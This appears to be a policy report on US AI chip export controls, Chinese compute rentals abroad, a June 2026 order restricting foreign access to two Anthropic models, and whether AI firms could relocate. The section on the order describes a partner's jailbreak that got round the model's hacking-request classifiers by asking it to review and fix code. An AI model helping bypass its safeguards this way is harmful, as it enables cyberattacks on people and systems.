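The 500 MW site OpenAI planned in Patagonia could have run about 357,000 H100s, seven times Argentina's limit, assuming each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. Under the 7% rule, an approved American operator could have built the site only if it already had about 5.1 million H100s worldwide.

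The weights control stopped a foreign data centre from receiving a copy of the model, but it did not stop foreigners from using the model over the internet. In June 2026, the US government restricted that kind of access for two Anthropic models.

According to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, the framework's main aim was to keep American technology from being used for foreign military applications, weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance. None of these uses requires a misaligned AI. The framework determined which countries could share in American AI, without limiting how much of it the United States could build.

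### Would the middle tier have turned to China?

Nvidia, AMD and several governments warned that countries in the middle tier would buy from China instead. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the framework had signalled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily rely on the United States for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

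China had few AI chips to sell them at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China. The full 200,000 would have filled the limits of four middle-tier countries. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement almost immediately. The warning may prove more accurate if Chinese production grows.

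The middle-tier states could also have banded together. The nearest example is the EU. The framework put 10 EU members in the top tier and 17 in the middle, but the European Commission objected on behalf of all of them and welcomed the framework's end. The Gulf states negotiated their own deals instead, which suggests that countries with something to offer Washington would rather bargain alone than join a bloc.

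The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the framework. It said the rule burdened companies and had damaged relations with countries that Washington had demoted to the second tier. The framework stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, but neither warning was tested because the framework was not enforced.

The United States moved from national limits on chip exports to bargaining. A draft that Tom's Hardware described in March 2026 would have required anyone planning a cluster of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips to invest in American AI infrastructure, and the host government to give security assurances. When asked about the draft's resemblance to the earlier framework, the Commerce Department called that framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous."

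### What governs chip exports now

The November 2026 chip rule finally deleted the framework. Its country limits are gone, and an exporter now has to ask where the chips are going, who owns the company receiving them and who will use them:

| Where advanced chips are going | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A company with Chinese headquarters, in any country | Yes |
| A Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia | Yes |
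| An American company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if it reports monthly and does not rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies |
| A data centre in Argentina with only American customers | No |
| The same data centre, if it will rent more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies | Yes |

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that about 40 countries already needed licences. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government thinks are more likely than most to let chips reach China. It also newly required licences for the UAE, except for deals in which every party has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

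Argentina is on neither list, so an American-owned campus in Patagonia could get its chips more easily than a Brazilian company could next door. That advantage may be worth more than Milei's promise not to regulate. But it depends on the US government, because the rule also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security add countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

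The restriction on renting can also apply to chips already installed. If a data centre in Chubut opened with American customers and later wanted to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company, it would need American permission. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked sites. Katten adds that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes the exporter knew about a forbidden use. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

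It isn't clear that the Bureau has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously told companies that export rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The Bureau had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed one. A legal challenge would still be difficult, since American export-control law leaves courts little room to review such rules.

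The US government has meanwhile become more willing to let companies sell chips directly to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau considers licence applications case by case. An American laboratory must test the chips, and for each chip model, the total computing power a company sends to China can't exceed half of what it sells in the United States.

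Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials were turning H200s away, then that Beijing had approved a first batch. But by May, none of the chips that Washington had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped. Data centres abroad can offer Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules do not allow to be sold to China. That may explain why Washington would approve hundreds of thousands of chips for China but require a licence to rent a Chinese company 750 in Malaysia.

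### Chinese computing in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad on a scale well above the new threshold. In March 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives of data for training an AI model. Their company had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data centre. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company had the use of about 2,400 chips for little more than the rent and the engineers' airfare.

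In November 2025 the newspaper reported a larger investment in Indonesia, where a local telecoms company bought 32 server racks, each with 72 Blackwell chips, for about $100 million after arranging for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, to use them. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a Southeast Asian cloud company. The American threshold is based on computing power, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. About 330 Blackwell chips would reach it, so ByteDance planned to use roughly a hundred times the threshold amount.

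These reports don't give a total for the region, and some Chinese use there doesn't involve frontier models. The Vanguard USA reports that the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for TikTok users.

Host governments have tightened their rules but want to keep the investment. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. The permit requirement helps stop chips from being sent to China, but it doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting them in Malaysia. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Singapore, the destination Manus had chosen, charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Its ministers valued the servers at $390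 million.

A data-centre operator in a host country such as Malaysia may lose access to new American chips if it keeps Chinese customers without a licence, but giving them up means losing income it may have counted on when it built the site. It could avoid the American rule by filling the site with Chinese chips, but Washington warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei AI chips risked breaking American export law.

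### Containment or security?

In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. His government sees the chip rules as part of this, and there is American evidence for its view. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States no longer wanted to stay just a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips and "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The licence rules also cover civilian research, so a university laboratory in Shanghai needs a licence even if it works only on cancer.

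The US government argues that it can't separate civilian users of chips in China, such as cancer laboratories, from the army. The same chips can train a medical model, search software for weaknesses or process intelligence, and American inspectors can't monitor how a chip is used once it is in China. Chinese policy also encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military. So a government that feared only military use might still restrict civilian sales.

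The controls amount to containment, although the H200 approvals show that it has limits. Both governments have reason to feel threatened, as in a security dilemma. Beijing has responded by telling state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips and by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Those measures give Washington more reason to worry about depending on China.

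### Did the controls slow China down?

The controls seem to have left Chinese developers short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less, and mentioned the American companies' greater computing power. Both men had an interest in making their results look more impressive, but they were in a good position to know.

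Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Efficient engineering explains some of this, but so do chips bought before the rules tightened, rented abroad or smuggled. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Because the seven-month gap arose under leaky controls, it is weak evidence of what complete controls would do.

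The controls probably also helped China's chipmakers by giving them customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Revenue at Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, grew more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, though he was campaigning to sell there again.

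China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 controls. It set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014. After the controls, private companies like Alibaba also had their own reasons to buy Chinese chips and help improve them. Advanced chips remain difficult for China to produce because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make them. In 2025 Huawei made up for weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one system. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's system could calculate faster than Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity.

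The evidence so far suggests that the controls slowed Chinese AI development in the short term and gave China's chipmakers a larger market in which to catch up. Selling H200s might shrink that market, which may be why Beijing hesitated to let them in. Chinese buyers also have reason to be cautious, because in April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and three months later said they could resume. A company that plans its data centres years ahead may prefer a slower Chinese chip to an American one whose licence Washington could withdraw within months.

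## The June 2026 American order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models without a licence. Within hours Anthropic had shut both models down for all its customers, including Americans. A foreign company that uses an American model over the internet can lose it this way because the model stays on the developer's servers, whereas a company that has bought American chips keeps them even if Washington later stops issuing licences.

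### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that appear to be hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

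At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company switched off both models that night and left its older ones running.

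A second letter, on 26 June, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

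### How a foreigner in Seattle can count as an export

Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

Suppose an Indian engineer works in Seattle on a temporary visa. If her employer shows her controlled chip-making technology, the law treats this as an export to India, and the employer needs any licence that such an export would require. Once she becomes a permanent resident, the employer can show her the same technology without a licence.

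Lutnick's letter therefore covered foreigners in America as well as people abroad, including some Anthropic employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a foreign engineer living in Seattle has an American one. Many requests also came through software that other companies had built on the models, and if 50 employees shared a tool, Anthropic couldn't tell from a request which of them was on a visa. Even a check that caught 99.9% of foreign users would have missed 100,000 people if Fable had 100 million foreign users, and each miss could have been a violation.

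It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export, because the user gets answers but never receives the model's weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security has previously advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, which also casts doubt on the November chip rule. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, but the bill was still pending in June.

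The government could reply that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

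Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that an answer which helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But the letter covered the models as a whole, not particular answers. It cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for barring Canadians. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the order a week later.

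### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's side. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

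Lutnick's letter described the danger differently, citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters. Bloomberg, which had seen the same letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Apparently, he named the risk required by the legal authority he was using but didn't explain how Fable or Mythos had created it.

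Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested weaker models, which found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If a Chinese model can do the same work, barring foreigners from Fable doesn't deny Beijing much.

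This is a good argument about what the Amazon researchers found, but it doesn't settle what else they might have found. Fable's safeguards restricted a model that Anthropic itself described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. A way around the safeguards that exposes something harmless might soon lead to one that exposes something dangerous. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of hacking.

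Outsiders can't easily decide who was right. The government never published its letter, though Bloomberg did on 16 June. The public knows Amazon's findings mainly through Anthropic and Sacks, who each had a position to defend. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. In S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing, he didn't explain what that evaluation had found, and the letter didn't either.

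The government also published no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous for foreigners. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two it could have used. The narrower standard would restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not, in which case Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence. The broader one would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others share it. Hoefer thinks the broader standard has more merit than its critics admit, because a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. This argument applies best to model weights, which people can copy. A developer can cut off online access in an evening, as Anthropic did, so a government loses less by waiting for evidence, though it can't undo any attack or distillation that has already happened.

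If both models had always done what Anthropic wanted, nobody could have persuaded Fable to bypass its safeguards, and Amazon would have had nothing to report. But Lutnick's stated fear would still have applied, since a foreign intelligence service could also use an obedient model.

### Security, a dispute with the company, or an advantage over foreigners

Commentators proposed three motives for the order. One was security, which fits how the order began and ended. The government acted on a report about weak safeguards and lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. There may have been other security worries. A single-source report said a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI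 Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

But security alone doesn't explain why the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The article noted that the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips.

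Some suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier that year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and boasted of having thrown the company out of the Pentagon. The government also reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar hacking capabilities.

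Two weeks later, though, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI was on much better terms with the government, so this weakens the case that a grudge against Anthropic led to the order. The government may have treated the companies differently because Anthropic refused a request and OpenAI accepted one. Still, if officials already disliked Anthropic, they may have been quicker to send it a formal order.

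The remaining theory is that Washington wanted to keep the best AI for Americans. The theory has some support, since the order distinguished between people by nationality and American organisations were the first to regain access. But Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the United States was deliberately using a "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. The order's legal form supports his view, because the Commerce Department was using a power over exports and so had to aim the order at foreigners whatever its motive. Americans also lost the models, which makes it less likely that the order was meant to give them an advantage. And the administration had been trying to sell the American AI stack abroad, as Kerry (2026) observes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

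Security therefore seems the most likely main motive, and the dispute may explain why the government acted so harshly. There is little evidence that it wanted to hold back allies. But the harm to a hospital in Leeds that lost Fable overnight was the same whatever the government intended.

### Permission without a licensing law

President Trump had not planned to license AI models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that in May he postponed an order that would have created a voluntary reporting system, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. The slimmer order he signed on 2 June kept review voluntary and disclaimed mandatory licensing, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence.

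The June order, as published in the Federal Register, can be read as consistent with Lutnick's letter, though the two seem to contradict each other. The order disclaims only licensing based on its own section about frontier models, and another section preserves every power that existing laws give to government departments. One of those powers is to send an "is informed" letter, notifying a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without prior public comment. Kessler told Congress that it also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

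The threat of another letter can make voluntary review hard to refuse. Kessler said companies now knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June order's procedure. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. Within a month, the government had decided when two leading developers could release their models, without a vote in Congress.

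Ball described this kind of system in *Leviathan Waking*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He imagined a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator, where officials boast that they don't license medicines but still decide who may take them. A formal regulator can be slow and stubborn, but companies at least know what they have to file. Apple knew it had to register its AI features in China and with whom, while an American developer in the summer of 2026 had to guess what would satisfy the Commerce Department and whether the previous month's answer still applied.

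Developers complained more about the method than about the review. OpenAI said this kind of government access shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It then promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Even after Lutnick lifted the controls, ending the licence requirement, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos.

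The case for informal control is that writing a public rule takes months, while developers release new models every few weeks. A government that has just learned of a dangerous flaw may need to act that day, and it can write the general rule later. By late 2026, however, the American government had not written one. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August and kept it secret.

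On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord isn't binding, so it didn't give the June practice a legal basis. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests the administration still sees the most powerful models mainly as a security matter.

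Congress could replace this with a statute. The compulsory review in the AI Security Act might suit developers better than a voluntary one, because it would at least have a deadline. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department could send another letter. The November chip rule removed the export category for model weights, but Lutnick hadn't relied on that category in June, so its removal doesn't prevent another letter.

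### What allies said and what they had already planned

Allied politicians reacted within days, and Nolan (2026) collected their statements in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI was now as essential as electricity, and that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AI capability was now the central question for national defence.

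None of these statements committed any money. The main plans for independence were older than the order:

- **European Commission.** It proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. One of its two main bills aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong test of European control.
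- **France.** President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment, most of it private, in February 2025. Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion when Nolan wrote, four days after the order. Talks that large had probably begun earlier.
- **Germany.** Deutsche Telekom announced a €1 billion data centre for industrial AI in Munich in November 2025. It planned the project with Nvidia and would fill it with Nvidia chips.
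- **Canada.** The government set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing power in its 2024 budget. Its politicians were already worried about dependence on the United States, after a year of tariffs and talk of annexation.

Although the order can't have caused these plans, it made them easier to defend by giving politicians a concrete example of a danger they had been describing for years. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never really felt it.

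### Did the order give friends a reason to build their own AI?

An 18-day shutdown is a weak economic reason to build a separate AI stack. Suppose a country gets 100 a year in value from the best American models and would get 80 from its own, after paying the extra cost. It would lose about 5 from an 18-day shutdown, even with no substitute, but 20 every year from using its own models. It would need to expect about 73 days of shutdowns a year before switching made sense.

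But if Washington cut access during a war or a large cyberattack, and each of those 18 days mattered about five times as much as an ordinary day, the country would do better with its own models. Allies thinking about defence, like Narayan, have more reason to pay for independence than a company that uses AI to write marketing emails. The order also made a shutdown seem more likely. Before 12 June the United States had never used export controls to cut off a particular model, and allies now know that it can do so in an afternoon. Lifting the order so quickly didn't restore much confidence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls American policy volatile and argues that this undercuts AI safety and governance worldwide.

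Building a whole stack is much harder than building a model. The data centre in Munich would protect Deutsche Telekom's customers from another order to Anthropic, but not from a change in American chip licences. A company could take a cheaper precaution by keeping a backup, such as a downloaded model that it can run on its own computers. Wachter suggests that Europe develop smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the scale of American ones. She doubts that a gap of a few percentage points in capability would justify the cost of an all-out race.

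Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so a company in Lyon that worries about Washington cutting off its access may well choose one of them. The think tank CEPA argues that Chinese competitors gained ground while the order angered Europeans. CEPA may be right, but nobody has shown that many customers switched during those 18 days, and Anthropic's older models remained available to everyone. A few governments, including Austria's, offered to host Anthropic itself.

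## Whether a frontier AI company can leave the United States

European politicians began courting Anthropic in March 2026, three months before the June order, because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic let the American military use Claude, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which relies on a later court opinion. Amodei refused, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain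 risk, a label the government had never given an American firm.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses technology it has bought. Anthropic replied that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violated Americans' rights. The designation threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and, more seriously, the company's business with other defence contractors. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

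Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,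 thinks the court will probably grant it.

### What Germany, Britain and Austria proposed

The German proposal came from one member of parliament, Matthias Mieves, the digital policy spokesman of the Social Democrats, the junior party in Germany's coalition. He wrote to Chancellor Merz and the president of the European Commission and suggested offering Anthropic a base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, money from a new alliance of European investors, including pension funds, and guaranteed cooperation from the Commission and leading governments. He didn't explain where the company would get its chips. Mieves admitted to the German broadcaster DW that the plan would probably fail, and said he wanted Europe to think bigger (DW, *AI*, 2026). Neither Merz nor the Commission is known to have made an offer.

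Britain's approach was more modest and came from the government itself. Officials drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in London as well as New York. The prime minister's office backed the effort, and officials planned to present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May, according to AI News (2026). Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain.

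Only the office plan fits what happened next. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June Anthropic was expanding in London, but so was OpenAI, which had no dispute with the Pentagon, so the British offer may have made little difference. According to a *Financial Times* report cited by PYMNTS, someone familiar with the talks had called the dual listing aspirational and unlikely. In November Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, in New York, and reports of its debut mention no London listing.

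After the June order, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, urging the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He mentioned legal certainty, market access and capital. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) points out that this could have meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or just an arrangement to store data in Europe. Virkkunen's office had not publicly replied by 29 June. Washington lifted the order the next day, which removed much of the urgency.

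Despite all this, Anthropic stayed in the United States. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco.

Countries that compete for AI companies usually promise them lighter regulation, as Argentina did. Mieves and Pröll, by contrast, wanted Anthropic because it had insisted on limits on its own product. Pröll wrote that Europe would not constrain the company but set it free, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. Britain's pitch was closer to the usual one, since it also advertised lighter regulation than the United States or the EU.

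Moving would not have freed Anthropic from the Pentagon's terms, though. Those terms apply to anyone who sells to the Pentagon, much like a market-based rule in a market with one customer. If Anthropic had been based in Berlin, it would still have had to accept them or lose the same contracts.

### Could Washington stop a company from leaving?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, argues that the American government could easily stop such a company from leaving. To escape the government's control altogether, a company would have to take its chips, money, intellectual property and staff abroad. If it kept renting computers from an American cloud provider, the government could still put pressure on it through the provider.

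The US government could refuse a frontier AI company a licence to take its controlled chips abroad, because American rules count shipping them out of the country as an export even if nobody sells them. Smuggling wouldn't work either, because the company would need millions of chips and smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time. The company could not easily buy replacements, because the government could threaten to cut off chipmakers that supplied it from American equipment and software.

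Anthropic's finances strengthen this already strong premise. The company rents much of its computing power, so it doesn't own many of the chips it would have to ship. By the end of September it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Moving its headquarters to Munich would not cancel those contracts. The premise would be weaker for a company that already had most of its computing abroad, but Redwood found no good estimates of where each company's chips are.

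If the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Almost any relocation would involve foreign banks, landlords or investors, so the Act could apply even if no chips moved. Redwood expects international banks to avoid the company because they need access to the United States.

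A court might ask whether an American company's wish to leave counts as a threat from abroad. Redwood thinks courts would accept a broad reading of that requirement. It also argues that the ruling against President Trump's tariffs under the same Act doesn't help the company, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is a restriction. That distinction is reasonable, but no court has applied it to a departing AI company.

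Model weights are much easier to move than chips, since an employee could carry them on a hard drive. But Redwood argues that taking them abroad would be a crime, that executives could go to prison for it, and that a powerful model appearing abroad without a long training run would expose the transfer.

The law is less settled than Redwood suggests. The export category for model weights is gone, so the government might need another letter like Lutnick's or a new export control. The emergency powers Act also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody has tested whether the exemption covers model weights.

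**Staff.** Redwood concedes that its measures probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money. China reportedly barred at least two of Manus's founders from travelling. The United States has not done this to AI founders, but it can restrict what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, and some engineers stopped work there. The department would need a new rule to impose a similar requirement on American researchers in Paris.

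Redwood expects the US government to block a frontier AI company from moving abroad, even to an ally. It compares such a move to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It also cites the White House's 2025 AI plan, which called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and similar views under President Biden. Redwood thinks the government might prosecute the company's leaders and cut off its cloud services, which would cause less diplomatic damage than broad sanctions.

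The US government could do without Anthropic as a supplier and still not want the company to leave, because it did not want anyone else to have Anthropic's technology. In June the Pentagon boasted that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). That same week, the Commerce Department was barring foreigners from the company's two newest models.

### Would a lawsuit help?

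Anthropic's case shows that a company can challenge the government in court and win, at least in part. Judge Lin issued a preliminary order in its favour on 26 March, less than a month after the government's first directives.

A company trying to leave would find it harder to get that kind of quick relief. The Pentagon could stop using Claude again if Lin turned out to be wrong, but a judge who let a company ship its chips and weights to London could not bring them back if she changed her mind. She would probably keep everything in place until the case ended. The case could take years, and the courts would have little power to review an export decision, as with the November chip rule. By the time the company won, its rivals might have released several generations of models.

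### Founders who start again

The founders could also leave the company behind and build another abroad. Redwood doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete.

Anthropic's history is evidence against that. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic four weeks later. In May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, according to trend's *Chatbot Claude*. But the founders stayed in San Francisco, with American investors and chips, and started when training a leading model cost far less.

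Money would be the main problem now. When Anthropic went public, its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That comes to about $1.9 billion before tax. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under its contracts with SpaceXAI alone, so the founders' proceeds would cover less than three weeks of those payments.

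It is possible to start a smaller AI company outside the United States. Yann LeCun left Meta and raised about $1 billion for one in Paris. That is enough to fund the different line of research he is pursuing, but not to buy as many chips as the largest American models use.

### Moving part of a company

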